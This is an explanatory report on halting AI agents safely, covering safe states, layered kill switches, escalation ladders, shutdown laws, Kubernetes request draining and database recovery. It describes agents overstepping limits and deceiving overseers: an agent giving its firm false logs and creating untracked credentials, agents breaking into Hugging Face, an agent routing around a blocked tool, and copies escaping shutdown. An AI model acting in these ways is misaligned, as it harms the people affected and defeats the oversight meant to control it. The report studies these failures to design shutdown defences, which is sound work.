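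A trading agent with open positions has no entirely safe state, because prices continue to move after it stops. Suppose it buys a million dollars' worth of shares and is halted immediately, before it can make a second trade to protect the company against a fall in the market. The company is then exposed to that fall. Orders the agent has already placed at an exchange may also go through after its process has ended.

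Selling everything does not work in every case. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent causes harm by selling a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and reversing the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. A fire sale can also push prices down. The broker Knight Capital had to sell positions at a loss after a faulty program built them up in 2012. A more careful definition of the safe state would be that all unfilled orders are canceled, existing protection stays in place, and a human trader controls the account but at first may only reduce risk.

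Equipment controlled by an AI model needs its own safe state, whatever happens to the model. Too much insulin from a pump can be fatal within hours, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets none can also become dangerously ill within hours. If the AI that adjusts the dose stops, the pump should usually fall back to a steady rate that a doctor set in advance. If the fault is in the pump itself, it may have to stop delivering insulin and sound an alarm so that the patient can inject by hand.

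A fallback for a whole country may take years to build. Perez imagines an agent that manages electricity and diverts so much of it to its own computing that the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water shut down. Stopping the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to regain capacity. Losing the plants is realistic, since a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026 with no AI involved. Because a kill switch cannot supply water, the safe state in this case includes stored water.

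### Defining it in advance, for each action

A coding agent can be safe to stop at one moment and dangerous to stop five minutes later, when it has moved on to a later step. A single safe state for the whole agent would be wrong at one of those times, so the agent's builders need to define one for each kind of action it can take. For each tool, they can record whether an immediate halt is acceptable, what condition it would leave the system in, and who or what would fix it. They also need to consider what happens if many copies stop at once.

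This work has to come before deployment, because a person facing an emergency has no time to do it and may not know what the agent was doing. Doing it early also lets the builders put the shutdown sequence in ordinary software. People who stop an agent because they no longer trust its model should not have to rely on that model to reverse a half-finished migration.

A safe state is still necessary even if researchers make models obey every stop command. Benavoli and colleagues, whose work Perez discusses, propose giving these commands absolute priority over a model's other goals. They concede that this is enough only if the systems around the model can handle the halt and reach a safe state themselves.

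Defining safe states in advance is difficult for two reasons. First, a system can misjudge its situation, as the Cruise car did, and correctly follow a procedure meant for a different event. Builders need a default for cases of doubt, and they should choose it by comparing the harm from each possible mistake. Second, an agent with permission to run any command has no finite list of actions for which to define safe states. Its builders can replace that permission with narrower tools, or they can require human approval for any action without a defined safe state.

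## The layers of a shutdown architecture

Several organizations may be able to stop the agent that corrects customer records. The company that deployed it can kill the agent program, the model's provider can close the company's account, a cloud firm can shut down the server, and the electric utility can cut off the building. Shutdowns farther from the agent generally interrupt more unrelated work.

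### From one request to the power grid

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, and they assume that whoever controls the switch is ready and willing to use it.

| Layer | Who holds the switch | Speed | What else stops | Graceful halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request or tool call | Operator of the agent program, or the model provider | Under a second to seconds | Usually nothing | Yes: let this call end and block the next |
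| Session | The same | Seconds | The rest of one conversation or task | Yes |
| Agent | Operator of the agent program | Seconds, plus any grace period | The agent's other tasks | Yes, if its builders provided one |
| User account | Model provider | Seconds to minutes | All the customer's other programs that use the model | Partly: replies can finish, but longer tasks break off |
| Model version | Model provider | Minutes to hours | Every customer's work on that version | Yes, especially with an older version as a fallback |
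| Whole service | Model provider | Minutes to hours | All customers' work on all models | Yes |
| Credentials and network | Account owner, cloud firm or network company | Seconds for one key, much longer for every connection | Anything that shares the key or connection | Rarely: the agent keeps running but can't finish |
| Facility | Data center operator | Minutes, or far longer if it takes a court order | Other tenants' systems | Yes, if the operator warns tenants |
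| Electricity grid | Utility or grid operator | Uncertain, because of legal hurdles and backup power | Possibly neighboring customers | Only if backup power lasts long enough |

Some companies already sell switches for the narrower layers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

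The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not pass, would have required a halt at the session layer. As Perez describes it, if a user of a companion chatbot expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the company would have had to stop the chatbot's replies until a human moderator reviewed the case. The bill would also have barred the company from describing the pause as a punishment.

When a provider closes a customer's account, the provider's model stops answering, but the customer's agent program keeps running on the customer's machine. Tool calls the program has already issued may still go through, and it may even be able to switch to another company's model. Closing the account also cuts off the customer's harmless programs, such as billing software that uses the same account.

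A government may be able to order a halt at the model-version layer. Perez notes that the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The fine for refusing is up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The deadline for a halt can be short. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 in June 2026, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

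The table's order is only approximate, because most layers have both narrow and broad switches. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore separate the intervention level (where the switch is) from the intervention owner (who can operate it) and the intervention action (what that person does). At the network level, the action might be to block one internet address or to cut the connections among many. Disconnecting a single chip, a hardware action, may affect fewer people than suspending a large customer's account.

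They recommend choosing the action to fit the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may only need to block an address or restrict access. If an agent has escaped without its deployer's knowledge, different owners may need to take several broader actions at once. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to halt it, who can carry out the halt and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. They can at least prepare the contact details in advance.

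### How each layer can fail

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, lists the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in order of escalation. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
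| 2 | Disconnect the network or revoke credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
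| 5 | Compel network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, the data center's landlord | Many private firms have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent is using computers abroad |

Compelled network disconnection comes after shutting down a whole building because a willing data center operator can shut down a facility alone, while cutting it off from outside requires the cooperation of every firm that connects it to the internet.

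To show how the early rungs could fail together, Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data center. The license gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut it down. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and creates credentials that nobody has a full list of. It collects payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing wrong because the agent gives it false logs.

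Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully cut the power in such a case. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. Even if a court ordered the power cut, the data centers might not shut down at once. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

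The scenario is invented, and it shows that the ladder can fail but doesn't indicate how often it would. It also assumes that the agent can't quickly move to other computers. If the agent could do so before anyone could detect it and order a shutdown, cutting the power probably wouldn't help. This is a serious limitation because running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so many more places could run the agent.

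Perez argues that an agent may have to be halted at several sites at once, and lists six: the model, the tool connections, the agent program's server, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply. If operators stop only the model, the agent program keeps running with its latest instructions, and if they stop only the program, any other copy of it can still use the model. Different companies usually control these sites, so somebody has to coordinate the shutdown.

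Specialists broadly agree that agents should be interruptible. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report includes interruptibility among ten non-binding principles for managing the risks of agents. Another is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs. According to the report, responsibility is spread among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, none of which can make agents safe alone. The report also notes that the practices behind the principles vary considerably in maturity.

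### One escalation, step by step

Suppose the agent that corrects customer addresses begins to misbehave. A reasonable escalation might go like this:

1. The agent tries to change a customer's bank details, which is not part of its task. The agent program has a rule against this and blocks the tool call. Nothing else stops.
2. The agent tries to make the same change with a different tool. Because it is now working around the block, the program ends the session at the next safe point and alerts the operator.
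3. Within an hour, two other sessions do the same thing, so the cause is probably not one strange task. The operator stops the agent, switches off its automatic restart and revokes its database credential.
4. The company tells the model provider that the agent is off, but the provider still sees similar requests arriving on the company's account. A copy must be running somewhere. The provider suspends the account, which also stops the billing software.
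5. The provider finds the same behavior at several unconnected companies, all using the same version of the model. It withdraws that version and moves customers to an older one.

People take each later step when they find evidence that the problem extends beyond what they have already stopped. If the older version behaved the same way, the provider would have to consider halting the whole service. If copies of the model were running on other companies' machines, halting the service wouldn't stop them, and the data center operators would have to act.

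Operators should skip steps on the ladder when the harm is severe and hard to reverse. If the agent in step 1 had been sending money to strangers, the operator should have gone straight to step 3 and investigated the cause later. Waiting for better evidence makes more sense when the next step would interrupt thousands of other customers.

People may also hesitate to halt a system because they are unsure what they are seeing. OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that an AI monitor now alerts staff to dangerous behavior, and responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If they are still unsure by then, they have to pause it. Half an hour is a long time for software, and OpenAI says it is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

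### How often somebody stops a harmful system

Perez looked for stops in the 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. After using 80 incidents to develop the questions, Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. AI was only incidental to the harm in 187. Perez found no stop in 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80 percent.

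In the other 241 incidents, the stop usually came from an institution:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| A government agency or other executive order | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

The automatic switches closest to the system were thus the least common kind of stop on record. They may still work well, because an event is unlikely to reach the database if a switch blocks a harmful tool call and nobody gets hurt. Perez acknowledges this bias, which also makes the 80 percent figure a poor estimate of how often people fail to stop AI systems in general.

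Perez also examined what was missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340, somebody had a way to stop the system but didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place, and 506 of those lacked legal or institutional authority rather than technology. Among the cases involving agents, however, 30 of 35 lacked the technology. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots, so the result is weak evidence about an agent in a company database.

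The classifications are uncertain too. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80 percent of incidents on what stopped the system and in 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Some of that agreement is chance, since "no stop" was usually the right answer. The models scored 0.46 and 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder and higher-stakes cases on which the models agreed and changed the classifications of five.

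A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a stop. Perez doesn't count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete, so the study lists no stop for a security robot that hit a small child in a shopping mall, although the mall took its robots out of service within days. Yet the study does count Uber's suspension of its driverless tests after a car killed a pedestrian. Perez also classified harms from deepfakes spread on platforms as cases where legal authority was lacking, but acknowledges that a reader could classify many of them as technical problems instead. The split between 506 and 126 depends heavily on that choice.

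Despite these objections, the database supports the fairly modest conclusion that the stops it does record usually came from people with authority over the system, and only occasionally from a switch inside it.

### What the law requires now

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements to stop something in seven. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Most of the requirements apply to a service or its use. For example, California's law requires a provider to revoke a customer's license if the customer removes the system's ability to label AI-made content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

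Only three of the 40 provide for stopping a system in operation:

- **The EU's AI Act** adds to its "stop" button a duty on the organization using a high-risk system to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority may press the button.
- **Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization** lets the head of any central government agency ask for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Whoever receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function in the first place.
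- **Vietnam's law** requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets government agencies require a suspension or recall when necessary. Perez considers this the most complete national scheme.

None of the laws in force covers the servers a system runs on, the chips or the power supply. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI include commitments to delay or withhold development or release, but none requires the company to build a way to stop a model that is already running.

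The survey leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. Those laws can be powerful. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the US government used an export-control order to get Fable 5 withdrawn. Counting only AI laws therefore understates what governments can stop, although few governments have a power designed to stop AI systems.

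### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American attempt to create such a power is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

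Within 90 days of the bill's becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the bill's four shutdown capabilities, which range from stopping inference to shutting the technology down. The U.S. House of Representatives text also describes a set of graduated measures for when there is a credible risk of a serious incident:

- slowing the system down, or limiting its users or computing power
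- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

The sponsors present this framework as one of the bill's main features. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says it would match the government's response to the severity of the incident. However, the bill only requires the Secretary to consider mandating the framework, and also to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

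The power to give orders is narrower. The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means one of the following outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
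- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The thresholds are uneven. An accident that kills nine people but causes little economic damage might not qualify, while a single trivial concealment would. Orders must be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent the worst overreactions to trivial concealments.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would have to verify this by an audit, inspection or similar review, and report to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also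 go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Breaking the law would carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. That seems long for an emergency, because the Secretary can't order anything until somebody has noticed the problem.

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by both the Hugging Face break-in and the Fable 5 affair, but the bill's text makes that doubtful. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems that companies offer to others. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they did the damage, but the fact that the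 model was unreleased would still be an obstacle. In the Fable 5 case, the government was worried about a way around the model's safeguards, which doesn't clearly match any kind of incident the bill covers.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off, or when that would be justified. This bill specifies who would use it and makes a reasonable attempt to specify when. It is weakest on what would be shut off, since it never defines "shut down". Perez adds that the bill doesn't specify the sequence in which to apply its measures. Unless a shutdown order specified whether to let customers' work finish, the company receiving it would have to decide.

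At the end of November 2026, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

### Other proposals

Feldgoise and colleagues link to two competing proposals, a Senate bill, S. 5417, and another House proposal from Representative Kean. *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill* (Mark, 2026) reports that in September the Senate blocked an attempt by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to speed up consideration of a kill-switch bill. The source is an investment blog, so the report deserves some caution.

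In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill whose "full shutdown" would have covered a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. On September 18, 2026, after a summer of incidents with rogue AI, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that would revive the kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

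The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), they would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, require independent safety testing and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. They are not yet law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of advanced AI, would bar states from imposing new obligations on audits and incident reporting, which are part of California's plan. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective, but has not published the revised text.

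The United Kingdom was further behind. Perez lists it among the countries with no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

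## Request draining: finishing what has begun

An operator drains a service by refusing new work while letting in-flight work finish. Draining ends when no work is left in flight or when the grace period runs out, whichever comes first.

The result of any graceful halt, including draining, depends on what counts as one piece of work. A draining chat server, for example, finishes the reply it is streaming but refuses the user's next message, even though that message belongs to the same conversation.

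### How Kubernetes does it

Kubernetes runs programs in pods. A pod is one or more containers (packaged programs) on the same machine, and it is usually one copy of a service. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes what happens when an operator deletes a pod:

1. The control plane marks the pod as terminating and sets a deadline, by default 30 seconds away.
2. It also marks the pod's network address as not ready, so that load balancers stop sending regular traffic there.
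3. Meanwhile, on the pod's machine, Kubernetes runs the pre-stop hook if the developers have provided one. This is a command that runs before the shutdown signal.
4. Kubernetes sends SIGTERM, the request to exit, to the main process in each container. A well-written server then stops accepting connections, finishes its in-flight requests and exits.
5. At the deadline, Kubernetes sends SIGKILL to every process that remains.

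The hook's running time counts toward the 30 seconds. If the hook is still running at the deadline, the pod gets a single 2-second extension. If the Kubernetes software on the pod's machine restarts during the wait, the whole grace period begins again.

Logging programs can run in a sidecar, a helper container that receives SIGTERM only after the main containers have stopped. The log then also covers the drain, provided the main containers finish in time.

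### Requests that arrive after the shutdown has begun

Nothing coordinates step 2 with step 4. Kubernetes may send SIGTERM before or after it removes the address, possibly with a delay in between, according to the engineering blog of Rakuten, the Japanese internet company. If a load balancer keeps sending requests to a server for three seconds after the server stops accepting them, all of those requests fail. At 100 requests a second, a shutdown meant to be graceful causes 300 errors.

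The usual remedy is a pre-stop hook that only waits several seconds. The server keeps accepting requests during the wait, and by the time SIGTERM arrives, the load balancers have normally stopped sending it new ones. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running language models across many machines, has a similar built-in wait. According to NVIDIA's *Graceful Shutdown*, a worker first removes itself from the directory of available workers, keeps serving requests for 5 seconds, and then begins to drain.

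In an emergency, this remedy lets a faulty server accept new work for several seconds after someone orders it to stop. The Kubernetes tutorial *Explore Termination Behavior for Pods And Their Endpoints* gives an exaggerated example, in which a web server has a grace period of 120 seconds and a hook that sleeps for 180. The server keeps processing requests for two minutes, until Kubernetes kills it.

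An operator who needs a faster stop can override the grace period. Katz (2024), in a conference talk on Kubernetes shutdowns, recommends one second as the fastest graceful stop. A grace period of zero forces the deletion, and the control plane erases its record of the pod without waiting for confirmation that the program has ended. Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods* warns that the program may keep running indefinitely. The operator would no longer see the pod listed and might believe that the halt had worked.

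### Why the service comes back

In the Kubernetes tutorial, the operator deletes the only copy of the web server and then lists the pods. The list shows the original still draining and a replacement created eight seconds earlier, so someone who deleted the pod to stop the service would temporarily have two copies instead of one.

This happens because the control plane maintains a desired number of copies for each service, here one, and no longer counts a terminating pod toward that number. To stop the service, the operator has to set the desired number to zero. The control plane then terminates every copy and creates no more. If the copies also have to stop quickly, the operator can then delete the remaining ones with a one-second grace period. Deleting them before setting the number to zero causes the control plane to create replacements.

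The number also has to stay at zero. Many companies use deployment tools that regularly restore a service's settings from a stored file, which may put the old number back. According to the Kubernetes documentation, even a container set never to restart can run again unexpectedly because of lost state or a broken connection to the control plane. The operator should therefore check again a few minutes later.

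### Retries

When one of several servers stops, its unfinished requests usually move to the others. Dynamo can retry disconnected streams on healthy workers, up to a limit the operator sets. NVIDIA's example allows three attempts. This works well when a single worker stops, and the customer may notice only a pause.

Stopping servers without draining them can cause problems when the remaining servers are busy. If ten servers are running at 80 percent of capacity and two stop, the other eight need all their capacity for the normal load and have none left for the interrupted requests. Those requests form a queue, replies slow down, clients give up waiting, and many of them try again. A client that retries three times sends four requests instead of one, so if every request fails, demand can reach four times its normal level. Draining the two servers first would avoid the interrupted requests,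 although the other eight would still be full.

If the whole service is shutting down, there is nowhere to send a retry. Dynamo's front end answers new requests with the code 503, which means that a service is temporarily unavailable, and client software often retries when it receives this code. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* explains that the standard retry policy in LangGraph, the company's framework for building agents, makes up to three attempts after a 503 if a developer turns it on. It waits half a second before the first retry and longer before the next. It does not retry after a 403, the code for "forbidden". An operator who expects to be offline for hours would do better to send a response that clients treat as final.

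### How much work a grace period saves

Suppose the remaining durations of in-flight work follow an exponential distribution with mean m. A grace period of length T then cuts off this share of it:

**e^(−T/m)**

Here e is about 2.718. For replies averaging 20 seconds and a grace period of 30 seconds, T/m is 1.5 and the share is 22 percent. For agent tasks averaging 30 minutes and the same grace period, T/m is 1/60 and the share is 98 percent. The table also includes Dynamo's default time limit for its front end (5 seconds) and the minimum that NVIDIA suggests for pods with long replies (120 seconds).

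| Average duration | Cut off after 5 s | After 30 s | After 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 78% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 1 minute | 92% | 61% | 14% |
| 30 minutes | 99.7% | 98% | 94% |

Letting even half of the 30-minute tasks finish would take about 21 minutes.

If reply durations follow an exponential distribution, a reply that has been running for a minute has, on average, as much time left as one that has just started, so the average total duration can stand in for the average remaining one. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of billions of requests on Alibaba's cloud, found that an exponential curve fits the reply lengths of ordinary language models remarkably well, with one obvious exception. The curve fits reasoning models less consistently, because they write out long working before they answer and their outputs are longer and more variable. The study measured length in tokens, so its results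 carry over to time only if the server produces tokens at a steady speed.

The durations of agent tasks are far from exponential. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A user's request took 4.3 minutes on average. If the durations were exponential, the median would be about 3 minutes, and one request in a hundred would last longer than 20 minutes. The actual median was 38 seconds, and one in a hundred lasted longer than 44 minutes.

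The figure for long tasks still holds, because it hardly depends on how task durations are distributed. A task can finish within the grace period only if it is already in its last 30 seconds when the order comes. Tasks that average 30 minutes spend at most one-sixtieth of their time in those last 30 seconds, so if tasks start at a steady rate, no more than 1.7 percent of those in flight can finish. By the same reasoning, a 30-second grace period would cut off at least 88 percent of the requests in *TraceLab*, and the formula gives 89 percent. The distribution matters more when the work is short compared with the grace period. If every reply took exactly 20 seconds, a 30-second grace period would cut off none of them, whereas the formula predicts 22 percent.

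### Cutting a streamed reply

T is the shortest time limit on the path between the model and the client, which may be shorter than the operator thinks. Dynamo's operator software gives its pods a 60-second grace period by default, but when the front end shuts down, it waits only 5 seconds for streams to finish. With 20-second replies, a 5-second wait cuts off 78 percent of them, while a 60-second wait would cut off 5 percent. Workers have a drain limit of 900 seconds, but Kubernetes would kill a slow one long before then. NVIDIA advises operators to keep every internal limit below the pod's grace period, but its own default for workers is above it.

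Some replies will be cut off whatever the settings, so the client needs a way to detect this. In its interface for hosted agents, OpenAI ends each turn (one cycle of work) with an event that marks it as completed, failed or cancelled. A draining server has time to send this event, but a server that receives SIGKILL doesn't, and the client can tell from the missing event that the stream ended early. In OpenAI's sample code, a stream that closes before the turn has ended raises an error and directs the program to retrieve the saved state, so that a partial reply isn't mistaken for a complete one. OpenAI notes that a tool may have failed even during a turn marked as completed.

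### Stopping an agent between steps

Thirty seconds is too short to finish a 30-minute task, but it is often long enough to finish one step. In the *TraceLab* sessions, the average step had about 12 seconds of model output and 17 seconds of tool use. The medians were about 5 seconds for model output and 0.1 seconds for tool use.

An agent program should stop after it has recorded one action and before it sends the next. The agent loop described in OpenAI's *Running agents* has such a point in every round.

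If the stop order arrives while the model is generating text, the program can abandon the call, because the text hasn't changed anything yet. On cancellation, Google's toolkit for building agents, ADK, cancels the model call, discards partial events and keeps those already committed to the session's history. Model output took up about 41 percent of the working time in *TraceLab*, so a stop order that reached a working agent at a random moment could take effect at once in roughly two cases out of five.

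The other cases can take much longer than the medians suggest. Only 4 percent of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they accounted for 85 percent of all tool time. A shutdown order that arrives during a tool call will therefore usually come during a slow one, such as a long test run.

LangGraph's drain feature waits for the current step to finish, however long it takes, then saves the agent's state and ends the run. If the step is failing and retrying, the drain also waits for the retries. With a limit of 60 seconds per attempt and the standard three attempts, this could take slightly over three minutes. With default settings, Kubernetes would kill the process after 30 seconds, in the middle of an attempt. LangChain tells developers to combine draining with a hard time limit.

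Eino, an agent framework from the open-source project CloudWeGo, gives the operator more choice. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* lists three ways to cancel: immediately, after the current model call, or after the current tool calls. An operator can combine the last two so that the agent stops at whichever point comes first. This combination seems the best choice for a misbehaving agent, short of an immediate halt. CloudWeGo notes that an agent stuck in a long call may never reach either point, and recommends a timeout after which the cancellation becomes immediate.

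Eino's cancel function affects only the top-level agent by default, and CloudWeGo advises developers to keep that default when in doubt. The advice is reasonable when a user has changed their mind about a request. In an emergency, the operator generally wants the sub-agents to stop too, and must either request that explicitly or use the command that shuts down the whole agent service. Both the graceful and immediate modes of that command apply to sub-agents.

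Many agents will already be between steps when the order comes. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined a day's traffic from a production coding agent, about 35,000 sessions. The median session spent only 20 percent of its lifetime running the model or tools, and the rest typically waiting for a person to approve something or send another instruction. An operator can halt these waiting sessions just by preventing the next step. Waiting for them to close could take all night, because some users leave a session open and go home. An idle session isn't always harmless, however, because it may be waiting for a sub-agent that is still working.

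### While a faulty system drains

Like any graceful halt, draining lets a faulty system keep acting for a while. If a server is generating 200 replies when draining begins, and one of them explains how to make a poison, the server finishes that reply too.

Draining is especially hard to justify for long tasks without stopping points, because the 30-second grace period lets only about 2 percent of them finish. The other 98 percent can do damage for another 30 seconds before Kubernetes terminates them.

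A compromise is partial draining, in which the system finishes reading and refuses to act on anything outside itself. A customer-service agent could finish looking up an order and tell the customer where the parcel is, but it could no longer issue a refund. LangGraph has a suitable hook for this. Code inside a running step can check whether somebody has requested a drain, and the example in LangChain's *Durable execution* uses the check to skip expensive work and return a minimal result. A developer could put the same check in front of every tool that changes something. The rules might look like this:

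| Tool call | During a partial drain |
|---|---|
| Reading the company's own database | Finish |
| A change the program has already sent | Wait for the result and record it |
| A new change, email or payment | Refuse |
| Fetching a web page | Refuse, because the address itself can carry data out |
| Completing a switch that is half done | Allow only if the builders approved it in advance |
| A general command, such as a shell script | Refuse, unless the program can tell what it will do |

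The last row is a serious limitation for coding agents. A command can read a file or delete one, and running commands was the most common kind of tool call for both agents in *TraceLab*, so a partial drain that refused all commands would be nearly a full stop.

Agent programs commonly pass a tool's error message back to the model so that it can correct itself, and LangChain recommends this for mistakes the model can fix. When a tool call is refused during a drain, this is counterproductive, because the model may look for another tool that does the same thing. The program could instead end the task at the first refusal, or call the model once more without any tools and ask it to summarize the unfinished work. That summary may help whoever takes over, though the tool log is better evidence if the model was at fault.

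All of these checks run inside the agent program. If the operator no longer trusts that program, something outside it has to refuse its requests, such as a database that no longer accepts the agent's write credential.

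## State persistence: what survives the halt

Some work is still unfinished when a grace period runs out, so an operator will eventually stop a system in the middle of a write. What survives depends on which data had reached permanent storage by then, and in what order.

### Lost buffers and half-written pages

When a program writes to a file, the operating system first keeps the data in memory. The disk controller may also have a cache, and most drives have another. The PostgreSQL documentation page *Reliability* warns that many of these caches lose their contents when the power fails. By default, many solid-state drives also do not empty their caches when commanded to.

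Two immediate halts can therefore lose different amounts of data. SIGKILL destroys the contents of the program's own memory, but the kernel keeps running and still writes out any data the program had already handed to it. A power cut can also destroy the data the kernel has not yet written out.

A power cut can also leave a write half done. PostgreSQL stores its data in pages of 8,192 bytes, while drives commonly write in sectors of 512 bytes, so one page takes 16 sectors. If the power fails after nine sectors, the page on disk has nine new sectors and seven old ones. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Full page writes* calls this a torn write. The list of records at the start of the page may then point to data that was never written at the end of the page.

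A halt can interrupt work that spans two systems and leave their records inconsistent, even when each system's own data is intact. Suppose an agent program marks an order as refunded in a shop's database but is halted before it requests the refund from the payment company. A repair tool checking either database alone would find no error, but the customer would not have received the refund.

### How a write-ahead log repairs a database

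Most databases protect themselves from crashes with a write-ahead log. The rule, as Postgres Pro's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* gives it, is that a description of each change must reach permanent storage before the change itself reaches the data files. Suppose an agent moves a customer from Oak Street to Elm Street in a PostgreSQL database:

1. The server changes the page in memory and adds a log record that describes the change.
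2. When the transaction commits, the server adds a commit record and forces the log onto the disk.
3. The server confirms the change to the agent program.
4. Some time later, perhaps minutes, the server writes the changed page to the data file.
5. At intervals the server makes sure that all changed pages are on disk and notes where in the log a recovery would have to start. PostgreSQL calls this a checkpoint too, although it isn't a separate copy of the data.

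If the power fails between steps 3 and 4, the data file still contains Oak Street. According to 2ndQuadrant's *wal internals*, the restarted server finds the last checkpoint's position in a small control file, reads the checkpoint record, and scans the log forward from there, redoing each change, including the one to Elm Street.

If the power fails before step 2 is complete, the log has no commit record and the customer's recorded address stays on Oak Street. A failure between steps 2 and 3 is more awkward because the change is permanent but the agent program never receives the confirmation.

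The log also allows recovery to repair torn pages. Before modifying a page on disk, the server writes a full copy of it to the log, and recovery can restore the page from that copy. Each log record has a checksum, so recovery can detect a damaged record. These protections fail if a drive reports a write as finished while the data is still in its cache. 2ndQuadrant warns that a power failure may then corrupt the database beyond repair.

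A database's log covers only the database's own files, so it can't unsend an email or complete a refund at another company. Recovery also restores bad data along with good, so if the agent had committed 399 wrong addresses before the halt, all 399 will be there afterwards. To remove them, an administrator can load an older backup and replay the log only up to the minute before the agent started, a technique that interdb.jp's *Write Ahead Logging (WAL)* credits to the same mechanism. This also removes every legitimate change made later.

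### A payment with no record

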